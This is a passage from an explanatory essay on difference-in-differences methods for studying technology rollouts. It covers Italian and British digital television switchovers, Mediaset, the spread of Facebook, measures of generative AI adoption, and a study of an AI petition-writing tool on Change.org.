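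Children could have switched from cartoons on the old channels to cartoons on the new ones, so this doesn't establish that they watched more television overall. In the 2025 version, fifth graders reported watching about one minute less a day after the switch, and sixth graders reported no significant change. Caria and colleagues later stopped using these answers, because pupils reported little more than an hour of viewing a day while the household panel recorded about three. That was reasonable, but it leaves the study without a good measure of total viewing time.

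### How a growing effect can change sign

Economists have often analysed staggered rollouts with a single regression, called two-way fixed effects:

$$Y_{at} = \alpha_a + \lambda_t + \beta D_{at} + \varepsilon_{at}$$

Y is the average score in area a and year t, α is the area's permanent level, and λ is the change that all areas share in that year. D is 1 once the area has switched and 0 before, so β is the effect of the switch. The regression estimates β correctly if trends are parallel and the effect is the same in every area and year. It can fail when areas switch at different times and the effect grows over time.

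Suppose a technology raises scores and reaches an early area in period 2 and a late area in period 3. Without it, both areas would have stayed at 0 for all three periods.

| Average score | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early area | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late area | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between periods 1 and 2 the early area gains one point and the late area none, which gives the correct effect of +1. Between periods 2 and 3 the late area gains one point, again the true effect. But the early area gains two points in the same time, because it is still benefiting from its own switch. Using it as the comparison gives

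$$(1 - 0) - (3 - 1) = -1$$

The regression averages the two comparisons, so it estimates an effect of zero. But the technology raised scores in both areas, by an average of 1.67 points across the three cases in which an area had it.

The econometricians de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille worked out the general rule in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*. The regression's estimate is a weighted sum of the effects in each area and period, and some of the weights can be negative. In the example the sum is

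$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{late,3} + \Delta_{early,2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{early,3} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(3) = 0$$

where Δ is the true effect in that area and period. The negative weight arises because the regression predicts from averages whether each area has the technology. The early area has it in two thirds of the periods, both areas have it in period 3, and it is present in half of all cases. The prediction for the early area in period 3 is therefore 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6, which is more than the possible maximum of 1. Since the area has less of the technology than predicted, it ends up on the comparison side. This would do no harm if every effect were 1, because ½ + 1 − ½ = 1. In the American newspaper data that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-analysed, 40 percent of the weights were negative.

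In the 2025 version, Caria and colleagues used a two-way fixed effects regression and left out provinces that had switched before the first test. They found that scores fell by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimates halved when they put those provinces back in. They interpreted this as dilution, but the problem in the example could also explain it. If scores were still falling in the provinces that switched first, those that switched later would look better by comparison.

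### Comparing only with areas still waiting

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, proposed a method that avoids the error by never using an area that has already switched as a comparison. They estimate a separate effect for each group of areas with the same switch date and for each later period:

$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{switched in } g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{not yet switched in } t]$$

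The first term is the change in the group's scores since the last period before its switch, and the second is the change over the same time in areas that have not yet switched. In the example, the estimated effect on the early area in period 2 is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1, which is correct. The method gives no estimate for period 3 because every area has switched by then. Researchers then average the separate effects, for instance by time since the switch, using weights that are never negative.

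Callaway and Sant'Anna's method can also use areas that never get the technology as the comparison. Italy had none, so only areas still waiting for digital television were available. According to *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), including the waiting areas even when both kinds exist enlarges the comparison group and may make the estimates more precise. The method still depends on parallel trends. When Callaway and Sant'Anna applied it to American minimum wages, they found that increases lowered teenage employment, but their own check found evidence against parallel trends.

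The method leaves few comparisons in Italy, because the national tests began only in the spring of 2010.

| Spring test | Pupils in areas that had switched | Pupils in areas still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 29% | 71% |
| 2011 | 64% | 36% |
| 2012 | 76% | 24% |
| 2013 | 100% | 0% |

The main estimates leave out the first six areas, which have no scores from before their switch, and the 2013 tests, because every area had switched by then. This leaves about 3.3 million of the study's 8.25 million test records from 10,927 schools. The full set includes some pupils more than once, since a fifth grader in 2010 was usually a sixth grader in 2011.

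The estimate for the second spring after the switch is based on even less data. It can come only from comparing areas that switched between the 2010 and 2011 tests with areas still waiting to switch at the time of the 2012 test, which were mostly in the south. The first group has only one test from before its switch, so there is no way to check whether its scores were already moving differently from those in the south. Caria and colleagues report only small, insignificant gaps before the switch for pupils as a whole, but they estimated those gaps from areas that switched later.

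Cheating could also bias this comparison, but only if it changed at a different rate in the south than elsewhere. In the early years teachers entered their own pupils' answers, and classes where outside examiners entered the answers scored lower on average.

### The falls in test scores

The table gives the estimated effect of the switch in standard deviations. Each p-value, in brackets, is the probability of an estimate at least this large if the switch had no effect.

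| Pupils and time of test | Literacy | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| All pupils, first spring | −0.036 (0.03) | −0.020 (0.64) |
| All pupils, second spring | −0.080 (0.01) | −0.119 (0.01) |
| Primary school, second spring | −0.128 (0.03) | −0.151 (0.03) |
| Middle school, second spring | −0.037 (0.25) | −0.090 (0.04) |
| Primary, mornings only, second spring | −0.152 (0.07) | −0.153 (0.18) |
| Primary, full day, second spring | −0.031 (0.66) | −0.166 (0.07) |

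The small effects in the first spring make sense, because most pupils had had digital television for only about five months. The estimates are larger for primary school than for middle school, as one might expect if younger children find it harder to turn off the television. But these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11 for literacy and 0.26 for maths).

Caria and colleagues suggest that cartoons took time away from learning. If so, the results of pupils who go to school only in the morning should have suffered more than those of pupils in full-day schools, because they have more free time. This was true in literacy, but in maths the two groups lost about the same. That difference between subjects is hard to explain if time was the main cause.

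The results for subgroups of pupils also changed between versions of the study. In the 2025 version, foreign-born pupils lost less than others in both subjects, and the abstract reported smaller losses for children of graduates. In the 2026 version, the difference by parents' education disappeared, and pupils with a migrant background lost less only in literacy, by an amount that could be due to chance.

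### Sixteen areas and a permutation test

The clusters here are the 16 areas, and only ten of them contribute to the estimates, so the estimates are less precise than millions of test records make them look. In the 2025 version, Caria and colleagues clustered by school, which gave them more than 5,000 clusters in each grade and standard errors of about 0.01, and nearly every result looked significant.

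Clustering standard errors by area is better but still unreliable, because with so few areas the usual formula tends to make them too small. A permutation test avoids the formula. Researchers randomly reassign the switch dates among the areas, estimate the effect again, and repeat this many times. They then count how often a random schedule gives an effect at least as large as the real schedule does.

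If two of four areas switch early, there are only six possible early pairs. Even if the real pair gives the largest effect of the six, chance alone would produce that result one time in six, no matter how many pupils took the tests. Caria and colleagues used 200 random schedules. In each subject, about 1 percent of these schedules produced effects as large as the real ones in the second spring. For primary school literacy in the first spring, the p-value rose from below 0.001 with clustering by area to 0.13 with the permutation test. The main estimates barely changed when the researchers left out any one of the ten areas, so no single area explains the result.

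The test assumes that any area could have had any date, but the government did not assign the dates at random. If scores in the south were rising faster for other reasons, the real schedule would stand out from the random ones even if television had no effect. The low p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the areas were comparable.

### From access to use

The falls of 0.08 and 0.12 are intention-to-treat effects. To estimate the effect on children who gained digital television, Caria and colleagues divided by the 40-point rise in decoder ownership:

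$$\frac{-0.08}{0.4} = -0.20 \qquad \frac{-0.12}{0.4} = -0.30$$

This treats the switch date as an instrument and assumes that the switch had no effect on the roughly 40 percent of households that already owned a decoder. The assumption matters a lot because these households were twice as numerous as those that still had no decoder a year after the switch.

The switchover may have affected even pupils whose homes already had a decoder. A home with a decoder on the living-room set might still have had an analogue set in a bedroom. In Britain, more than 75 percent of households had at least one analogue-only set three years before its switchover began. Some families with a decoder may have kept watching the old channels out of habit until the analogue signal disappeared. Pupils could also have been affected through their classmates, for example if a teacher slowed down for children who had stopped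 doing their homework.

There is also an error in the other direction, because households in areas still waiting for the switch were buying decoders too. The switch therefore widened the gap in ownership between areas by less than 40 points, which is why Caria and colleagues described their estimate as a lower bound in the 2025 version. The table shows how much each assumption changes the answer. The 10-point rise in the last row is invented for illustration.

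| Assumption | Divide by | Literacy | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only new owners affected | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Earlier owners affected half as much | 0.6 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Earlier owners affected equally | 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Only new owners affected, and ownership rose 10 points in waiting areas | 0.3 | −0.27 | −0.40 |

The higher figures are hard to believe. A loss of 0.30 in about a year and a half would be more than half the gain that poor American children made from two years of the Perry preschool programme. The falls of 0.08 and 0.12 are safer to quote because they do not depend on who was affected.

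### Gains in Britain

Britain switched to digital television in the same years, and test scores there rose. Nieto Castro compared pupils across more than 32,000 small geographical units. According to Lund University, the records run from 2006 to 2019. Unlike the Italian records, they include years before any area switched, so researchers can check whether scores in different areas were already moving differently before the switch.

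The number of independent cases is much smaller than 32,000, though, because each of Britain's 81 main transmitters switched together with the relays that repeated its signal, 1,154 in all. Those 81 groups are still far more than Italy's ten areas.

The British estimate has its own scaling problem. *Television, Time Use and Academic Achievement* (Nieto Castro, 2019), an earlier version based on school averages, reports a gain of 0.028 standard deviations, the same as in the 2017 draft. Average viewing rose by 34 minutes a day over the switchover, from 224.7 minutes. Multiplying 0.028 by 224.7/34 gives a gain of 0.185 from the average amount of daily viewing. This figure is less believable than the 0.028 because the 34 minutes comes from comparing the whole country in 2008 and 2012, and other things could have changed viewing in those years. The calculation also assumes that the first hour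 of television helps as much as the fourth.

Caria and colleagues offer several reasons why the two countries might differ. One is that Nieto Castro studied 11-year-olds, and in Italy older pupils lost less than younger ones. But English pupils take the test at age 10 or 11, the usual age of Italian fifth graders, and the 2025 version found that fifth graders' scores also fell, so age can explain only part of the gap.

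A better explanation may be what the new channels showed and which activities viewing replaced. In Britain, the mix of programmes people watched hardly changed, and for disadvantaged children the extra viewing replaced time in risky company. In Italy, the new channels showed mostly cartoons, and most primary pupils had their afternoons free. This fits the American result from the 1950s, when preschool television seemed to help less advantaged children most. But nobody has measured what Italian children gave up to watch more television, so the explanation remains a guess.

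Nieto and Suhrcke (2021) studied the same British switchover in *The effect of TV viewing on children's obesity risk and mental well-being* and found that access to the digital signal considerably worsened children's scores on a measure of mental health difficulties. Higher test scores therefore do not mean that the switchover was good for children overall.

### Italy's earlier wave of entertainment television

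Italy had already had one large expansion of entertainment television. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi, later prime minister, built the private network Mediaset out of local stations. About half the population could receive it well by 1985, and almost everyone could by 1990. Entertainment and films filled 90 percent of Mediaset's airtime, and it had no news programmes until 1991, whereas news and education filled 56 percent of airtime on the state channels.

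*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei 2018, published in the American Economic Review in 2019) compared towns by the strength of their Mediaset signal in 1985. Like Olken's study in Indonesia, it relied on differences in signal caused by hills and mountains. For people who were under ten in 1985, a signal one standard deviation stronger in the place they came from lowered numeracy scores on adult tests in 2012 by about a quarter of a standard deviation and literacy scores by about a fifth. The signal had no significant effect on people who were older in 1985.

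This supports the idea that young children are the most vulnerable, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The survey tested only 4,598 people of all ages, and the literacy estimate is less than twice its standard error. In military records covering 1.36 million men born from 1973 to 1978, the same difference in signal lowered scores by only 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The harm was clearer among the lowest scorers. The share of men who scored too low to serve rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 2.4 percent. The military result probably gives a better idea of the typical effect, at least for men, because the sample is much larger.

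Towns with a stronger signal were somewhat richer and better educated, even compared with their neighbours. Durante and colleagues controlled for both differences, and any remaining bias would probably lead them to understate any harm to test scores. They also found that a stronger early signal raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by about 0.9 percentage points in 1994, without significantly changing turnout.

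All of these estimates compare children who got Mediaset earlier with children who got it a little later. Durante and colleagues calculated that by 1990, towns reached before 1985 had received the network for about seven years and the others for about four. The estimates therefore measure only the effect of about three extra years of access.

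## How generative AI spread, and which comparisons remain

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and in most countries anyone with a phone or computer and an internet connection could use it from the same date. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 400 million by February 2025.

Television is easier to study than generative AI because stations opened over more than a decade, whereas nearly everyone got access to AI together and then decided individually whether and when to start using it. The speed of adoption is a lesser difficulty for researchers. In many American markets, about 70 percent of households bought a television within roughly five years of being able to receive a signal. About 33 percent of working-age Americans were using generative AI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

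### Who uses generative AI

The newest worldwide figures come from Microsoft, which estimates every quarter how many people aged 15 to 64 use a generative AI product. Most of the figures below come from an account of Microsoft's latest report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). Those for South Korea, the United States and Japan come from a Chinese account, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

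| Place | Users, April to June 2026 (percent of people aged 15 to 64) |
|---|---|
| World | 18.8 |
| Global North (richer industrial countries) | 28.8 |
| Global South (most of Africa and Latin America, parts of Asia) | 16.2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 64.3 |
| Ireland | 49.9 |
| United Kingdom | 43.7 |
| South Korea | 40.6 |
| United States | 33.0 |
| Japan | 24.7 |
| Thailand | 13.4 |

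The gap in use between North and South widened from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 points in early 2026, when use was 27.5 percent in the North and 15.4 percent in the South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It is now 12.6 points. Across countries, use rises closely with national income per person (rank correlation 0.83).

Use of generative AI also varied with language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites earlier work on countries whose main languages are scarce in AI training text, which found that use was 20 percent lower than population, wealth and internet access would predict. In the paper's own data, from users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024, people in Asia and Africa wrote in English far more often than the number of English speakers there would suggest.

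The best figures by age and education come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, which asks people whether they used a generative AI tool in the past three months. In 2025, 32.7 percent of people aged 16 to 74 had done so, and 63.8 percent of those aged 16 to 24. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, gives shares of 49.0 percent for people with higher education, 25.7 percent for those who finished only upper secondary school and 22.3 percent for those who did not finish it.

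The least educated group includes many teenagers who are still at school, because Eurostat classifies people by the highest level they have completed. That probably explains why less educated people in Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania use AI more than the national average. Even so, the education gap seems smaller than it once was for the internet. Watanabe compared AI use in 16 European countries with internet use in the year when each country had a similar share of internet users. The typical gap between the most and least educated was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet. The sample excludes most of the countries where the internet spread early.

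### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Microsoft can see visits to AI sites only from Windows computers and tablets whose users share diagnostic data. Misra and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use these visits to estimate the share of the whole population that uses AI. If 40 percent of Microsoft's users in a country visit AI sites and half the population has a computer, desktop users of AI make up 20 percent of the population. If people there use the internet as much on phones as on computers, they assume that phone users of AI also make up 20 percent. They then subtract 4 percent (0.20 × 0.20), their estimate of the people who use AI on both, and arrive at 36 percent.

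The phone part of this sum is a guess, because it assumes people split their AI use between phones and computers the way they split the rest of their internet use. Misra and colleagues concede this is hard to check. The estimates also count one visit in the period the same as daily use, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out.

When few users in a country share their data, Misra and colleagues blend the country's figure with the world average. If users there share data at half the average rate, the country's own figure gets half the weight. If 40 percent of Microsoft users in such a country visited AI sites, compared with 15 percent worldwide, the blended figure would be 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 15 = 27.5 percent. The country's lead over the world average would shrink from 25 percentage points to 12.5.

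Some countries have no AI adoption figure of their own. The country table in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* lists 9.3 percent for twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Niger, because each is assigned the regional average. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* names Malawi as a place where language holds back AI use, but Malawi's published figure is identical to those of Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so it can't be evidence about Malawi's languages in particular.

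The European survey offers a check on the rest.

| Country | Microsoft, second half of 2025 (ages 15 to 64) | Eurostat, 2025 (ages 16 to 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| Hungary | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| Bulgaria | 27.3% | 22.5% |
| Portugal | 24.2% | 38.7% |
| Lithuania | 22.4% | 36.9% |
| Greece | 19.1% | 44.1% |

Microsoft's figures and the survey agree for Hungary and roughly for Spain, but Microsoft puts Greece well below Bulgaria, while in the survey Greece is at nearly twice Bulgaria's level. Age doesn't explain this, since the survey includes more older people, who use AI less. People may misremember or exaggerate what they use, but their answers at least cover phone use, which Microsoft has to infer. Microsoft's figures are good enough to show that AI has reached nearly every country and that use is growing, but not how much more one country uses it than another.

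### How AI differs from television

The table sets out the main differences and the part of difference-in-differences that each one strains.

| Television | Generative AI | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stations opened over more than ten years | Most countries got access on one date | Places still without the technology |
| Households had to be in range and buy a set | People use devices they already own | Differences in access that people did not choose |
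| A whole town got a signal together | Each person decides | Parallel trends between users and non-users |
| Programming changed over years | Products change within months | The same technology for early and late groups |
| Signals faded with distance | Text and markets carry effects everywhere | A comparison group that the technology does not affect |
| Many places had no station for years | The group without AI is shrinking | A comparison group that stays the same |

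The single launch date is the most serious of these, because it makes AI's average effect common to all groups, and comparing groups can't reveal an effect they all share. Some countries and groups got AI tools later than others, but often by only weeks or months.

### What a three-month lead can reveal

Gentzkow's estimate for American television gives an idea of how little a short lead reveals. Each year of television lowered turnout by 0.136 points, with a standard error of 0.041. A place that got television three months before another would have lost

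$$0.136 \times \tfrac{3}{12} = 0.034 \text{ points}$$

more turnout, which is less than the standard error on the yearly estimate.

Even that comparison makes the short lead look more useful than it is. Gentzkow's standard error is only 0.041 points of turnout per year because many counties got television years before others. The middle wave typically led the late wave by about four years, and over that time the error amounts to 0.164 points. If his data can measure a gap between early and late counties about that precisely, the chances of detecting television's effect depend on the lead as follows.

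| Lead | Expected gap in turnout (points) | Gap divided by 0.164 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.034 | 0.2 |
| One year | 0.136 | 0.8 |
| Four years | 0.544 | 3.3 |

Researchers usually want the last figure to be about 2 or more. Reaching 2 with a three-month lead would take roughly 90 times as many counties, and the United States has only about 3,000. Alternatively, the technology would have to lower turnout by 1.3 points a year, about ten times as fast as television did.

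Congressional elections are also two years apart, so a three-month lead has only a one-in-eight chance of including one. If it doesn't include one, a researcher would have to hope that the early places stay behind after the others catch up.

This arithmetic applies to effects that build up slowly. If a chatbot changes how students write essays within a week, a three-month lead can be long enough to measure the whole change. Short leads are therefore more useful for studying homework than for studying voting, trust or friendship.

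### Facebook, college by college

Facebook's spread falls between television's and AI's. Students used it on computers they already had, and each decided whether to join, but at first they needed an email address from a college Facebook had admitted. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, added other colleges in batches, and opened to the general public in September 2006.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates when Facebook reached each college with a long-running survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges that did not have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, and symptoms of depression accounted for much of this.

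The estimate is an intention-to-treat effect because it includes students who never joined Facebook, though most joined quickly. More selective colleges tended to get Facebook first, so the result would be wrong if mental health at those colleges was already worsening faster than elsewhere.

The admission rule made this comparison possible. A student at a college without Facebook couldn't join, and had few friends at other colleges to follow on it. Colleges waited from a few months to about two years for access, long enough to observe an effect on mood but probably not one on turnout. ChatGPT had no such rule, so a university that buys a chatbot licence for its students today doesn't recreate the Facebook experiment, because students at other universities can already use free versions.

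The study also applies only to the Facebook of that period. The News Feed, which shows users a stream of their friends' activity, arrived in September 2006, the month Facebook opened to everyone. By then no colleges were still waiting for access, so the same comparison can't measure the News Feed's effects.

### Choosing when to start

Generative AI's launch raised use almost everywhere at once, so its date can't explain why one person uses AI and another does not. The date therefore can't serve as an instrument the way a television station's opening date did. Researchers can still use traits fixed before the launch to identify whom it affected more, as studies of college grades do.

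If they compare users with non-users instead, the timing of each person's decision can create a false effect. Suppose a student who normally scores 60 has a bad term, scores 54, and starts using a chatbot. Next term she is back to 60, as she would have been anyway. A classmate who never uses it scores 60 both times. Difference-in-differences gives

$$(60 - 54) - (60 - 60) = +6$$

although the chatbot did nothing. Baker and colleagues raised the same concern about states that might have expanded Medicaid after a bad year. It matters more for AI, because a student can start using a chatbot the evening she gets a poor mark, whereas nobody could get a television station that way.

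People also keep leaving the group of non-users. Imagine 100 pupils who don't use AI, of whom 60 are keen and score 60 while 40 are less keen and score 50. Their average is 56. If 40 of the keen pupils start using AI, the average of those who remain is

$$\frac{20 \times 60 + 40 \times 50}{60} \approx 53.3$$

The non-users' scores appear to have fallen by 2.7 points, though nobody's score has changed. Following the same pupils from year to year fixes this problem, but the remaining non-users are still likely to be unusual in an age group where nearly two thirds already use AI.

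### Products that change within months

A technology can also change between the time one group gets it and the time another does. South Korea is the clearest example for AI. AI use there rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later, which Microsoft credits to government policy, a craze for AI-made cartoon images and better models. On a benchmark built from the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. A Korean student who started with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and one who started with GPT-5 in late 2025 adopted different tools, even though a survey would count both as ChatGPT users.

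For example, suppose pupils at school A start using a chatbot in 2023 and pupils at school B in 2025, while pupils at school C never do. The 2023 version lowers essay scores by one point and the 2025 version by three, however long a pupil has used the chatbot. Averaging the first-year effects at A and B gives a loss of two points, which is wrong for both versions. School A's loss also grows from one point to three when the new version comes out. A researcher could easily mistake this for harm that builds up with use and predict a further loss the next year.

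Comparing schools A and B in 2025 would help, because both then have the same chatbot version but A's pupils have used chatbots for two years longer. If both schools have lost three points, the loss depends on the version rather than the length of use. This comparison requires A and B to be otherwise alike, and a third school that still doesn't use AI.

Television also changed, for example when Canadian public stations added local bulletins, but such changes took years, and one station's viewers didn't all switch to a new station overnight. When a company replaces its chatbot's model, most users get the new one at about the same time, so again no group stays on the old model for comparison. Most people may be using a different model by the time a study of one is published.

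### Effects on people who do not use AI

AI affects people who don't use it, so distance doesn't isolate a comparison group from it as it did from television. Someone who never opens a chatbot still reads text that other people wrote with one, and when a teacher redesigns an assignment because some pupils use AI to cheat, the whole class gets the new assignment.

Spillovers through markets can make AI's effects look larger or smaller than they are. Suppose two illustrators each get ten commissions a month. One starts using AI, works faster and takes two commissions from the other, so they now have twelve and eight. Difference-in-differences gives (12 − 10) − (8 − 10) = +4, although the illustrator who adopted AI gained only two commissions and the total didn't change. If AI instead lowered the price of illustration for both, the subtraction would remove their shared loss, and AI would look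 less harmful than it was. In studies of one occupation, the direction of the bias therefore depends on whether non-users lose work to users or suffer the same loss as users do.

### Comparing countries with high and low use

Microsoft's estimates of AI use in the second half of 2025 ranged from 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates to 5 percent in Cambodia. Comparing countries would not isolate AI's effects, because those with high use differ from the others in ways that also affect schools, jobs and politics. They are mostly rich, and some had governments that were promoting AI for other reasons. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and South Korea announced in late 2025 that it would expand its AI-focused science high schools. If Korean test scores rise, the cause could be those schools rather than AI use. Comparing heavy television viewers with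 light ones raises the same problem, because people who choose to watch more also differ in other ways.

Difference-in-differences doesn't solve the problem, because here even a small difference in trend matters a good deal. Almost nobody used these chatbots before November 2022, so the North's use has since grown by about 12.6 points more than the South's. To estimate the effect on each user, a researcher would divide the difference in outcomes by 0.126. Suppose that the share of people who trust others fell by half a point more in the North than in the South, for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate would be

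$$\frac{-0.5}{0.126} \approx -4$$

points of trust lost per user, all of it false. Errors in measured use add to this. If Microsoft's blending halves the measured gap between two countries, as in the invented case above, the estimated effect per user doubles.

People in different countries also use AI for different things. Daepp and Slaughter classified 686,722 Copilot conversations from 227 countries and territories, and found that schoolwork made up a larger share in poorer countries and leisure a larger share in richer ones. Their data come from early users of one product in 2024, so the pattern may have changed since. If it has not, comparing high-use with low-use countries also partly means comparing leisure use with schoolwork.

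These objections apply less to a delay that a company or regulator imposes on a whole country, since people there did not choose to go without the tool. The reasons for the delay and its length still matter.

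## AI tools that reached countries at different times

Companies and governments have held some AI tools back from particular countries. Most of these delays lasted less than a year, and people could usually use another AI tool in the meantime. Researchers have therefore mostly used the delays to study things that can change quickly, such as how people write, how much code they produce and which websites they visit.

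### An AI writing tool on Change.org

Change.org is a website where anyone can write a petition and ask others to sign it. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a full petition from a short description of a cause. The company opened the tool to all users in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October, and to users in Australia in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the eleven weeks in between to estimate the tool's effect on petitions and the support they attracted.

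Two Change.org employees told the researchers that the Australian delay came from internal logistics. For a study's purposes, that is a better reason than most in the television studies, where stations usually opened first in big, rich places.

Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions posted from 2022 to 2024. Their main analysis compares English-language petitions from the four countries in the eleven weeks with those from the 65 weeks up to the start of April 2023. It leaves out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on an unknown share of users and changing its instructions. For each country and week they calculated figures such as the median length of a petition, which reduced 279,131 petitions to 304 observations (4 countries × 76 weeks).

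The study measured the similarity of petitions using a model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. It then averaged the similarity of every pair of petitions from the same country and week.

The table shows two 95 percent intervals for each effect, one treating months as the independent cases and the other treating countries as the independent cases.

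| Outcome | Before the tool | Effect of access | Interval by month | Interval by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length (words) | 110 | +54 | 47 to 60 | 39 to 68 |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.240 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 | not reported |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 | −8.3 to +3.3 |
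| Petitions with ten or more signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | below zero (p = 0.001) | −11.6 to +0.95 |

Access to the tool made the median petition 49 percent longer and petitions 23 percent more similar to one another. These results are convincing because similar changes appeared in Australia once it got the tool, and another cause would have had to reach the four countries on the same schedule. Before the tool arrived, for example, fewer than 1 percent of petition titles in any month contained the word "implement". The share jumped to 4 or 5 percent in October 2023 in the three countries that got the tool first, and it jumped in Australia around December.

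There is no sign that the longer petitions won more support. The estimates for signatures and comments are both negative, but the fall in comments could easily be due to chance, and so could the fall in signatures if countries are treated as the independent cases.

The lack of extra support is odd, because the writing seems to have improved. Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions, and the average score for writing quality rose from 2.7 out of 5 before the tool to 3.4 after it. Each extra point for persuasiveness multiplied a petition's odds of getting a comment by about 2.4 before the tool, but by only about 1.2 afterwards. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack local detail, readers may suspect AI, or people may do less to promote a petition they barely wrote, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

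The study also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who had the tool only for their second petition, that petition was 39 percent longer than the first, and its odds of getting a comment were 25 percent lower. But the odds also fell by about 17 percent among people who had the tool for neither petition, and the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance. The data on repeat writers therefore confirm the change in length but add little evidence that AI reduced support.

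### One country for comparison

The intervals by month are too narrow for judging support because they do not account for events that affected Australia alone for several months. Intervals by country do, but with only four countries they are even less reliable than those for Italy's 16 television areas. A permutation test would not help either, because there are only four ways to pick one waiting country, so even the most extreme result would have a p-value of 0.25.

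Only about 200 of the petitions each week came from Australia. If 35 percent of petitions normally get a comment, chance alone would often move the weekly share of Australian petitions with a comment by three percentage points or more. Australia also held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the comparison, which may have changed what Australians petitioned about and how many of them paid attention.

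New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but Corpus and colleagues left them out of the main comparison because their earlier trends, unlike Australia's, did not match those of the countries that went first. They also ran a placebo test with an invented launch in October 2022 and found no effect. They got similar results when they compared each early country with a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India that closely followed its past. These checks are sensible, but choosing a comparison country because its earlier trends matched can hide a slow drift, as Roth's simulations showed.

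The omitted test period makes a drift more of a concern. The middle of the eleven weeks is 64 weeks after the middle of the earlier period. If the share of petitions with a comment had been falling by 0.04 points a week relative to Australia, the gap over that time would be

$$64 \times 0.04 \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

which is as large as the estimated effect. A drift that small would be hard to see in weekly data that jump by several points. It could not explain the change in length, which is far bigger and appeared as soon as the tool did.

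Australians could also use ChatGPT to write a petition. Corpus and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the tool's drafts, and in the last week before Australia's launch it flagged 68 percent of petitions in the countries with the tool and 28 percent in Australia. Some of these are mistakes, since it also flagged about 9 percent of petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The comparison is therefore between a country where AI help was built into the page and one where people had to look for it, and the difference in AI use was about 40 points. If the tool affected support only by changing who wrote with AI, the effect on each additional AI-written petition is about

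$$\frac{-2.5}{0.40} \approx -6 \text{ points}$$

with an interval, by country, from −21 to +8. An eight-point gain on a base of 35 percent would matter a lot to someone running a campaign. The data are therefore consistent with AI hurting petitions, doing nothing or helping them somewhat.

### Which civic effects the petitions can reveal

The design can measure how a built-in tool changes what people write to the public and how readers respond in the first weeks. The finding that petitions became more similar is probably the most important for civic life, because a politician who receives fifty petitions in the same style may find it harder to tell which come from people who care. Some of the similarity may be specific to this product, though, because every draft came from one model with one set of instructions. Petitions became noticeably shorter when Change.org briefly switched to another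 model in 2024.

It is much harder to say whether AI led more people to petition. Corpus and colleagues could not use difference-in-differences here because the number of people writing petitions was already trending differently in the four countries. They instead compared the number with a forecast from earlier data and found no clear change in either direction. They also lacked a good measure of whether petitions succeed. Petition writers declare their own victories, only 1.4 percent of petitions have a declared victory, and some of those have no signatures.

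Average support can also stay the same even if AI helps individual petitioners. If readers leave a fixed number of comments each week, petitions written with AI could draw comments away from other petitions without changing the country's average. Comparing countries would also miss any distrust of petitions that ChatGPT caused equally in all of them in 2023.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

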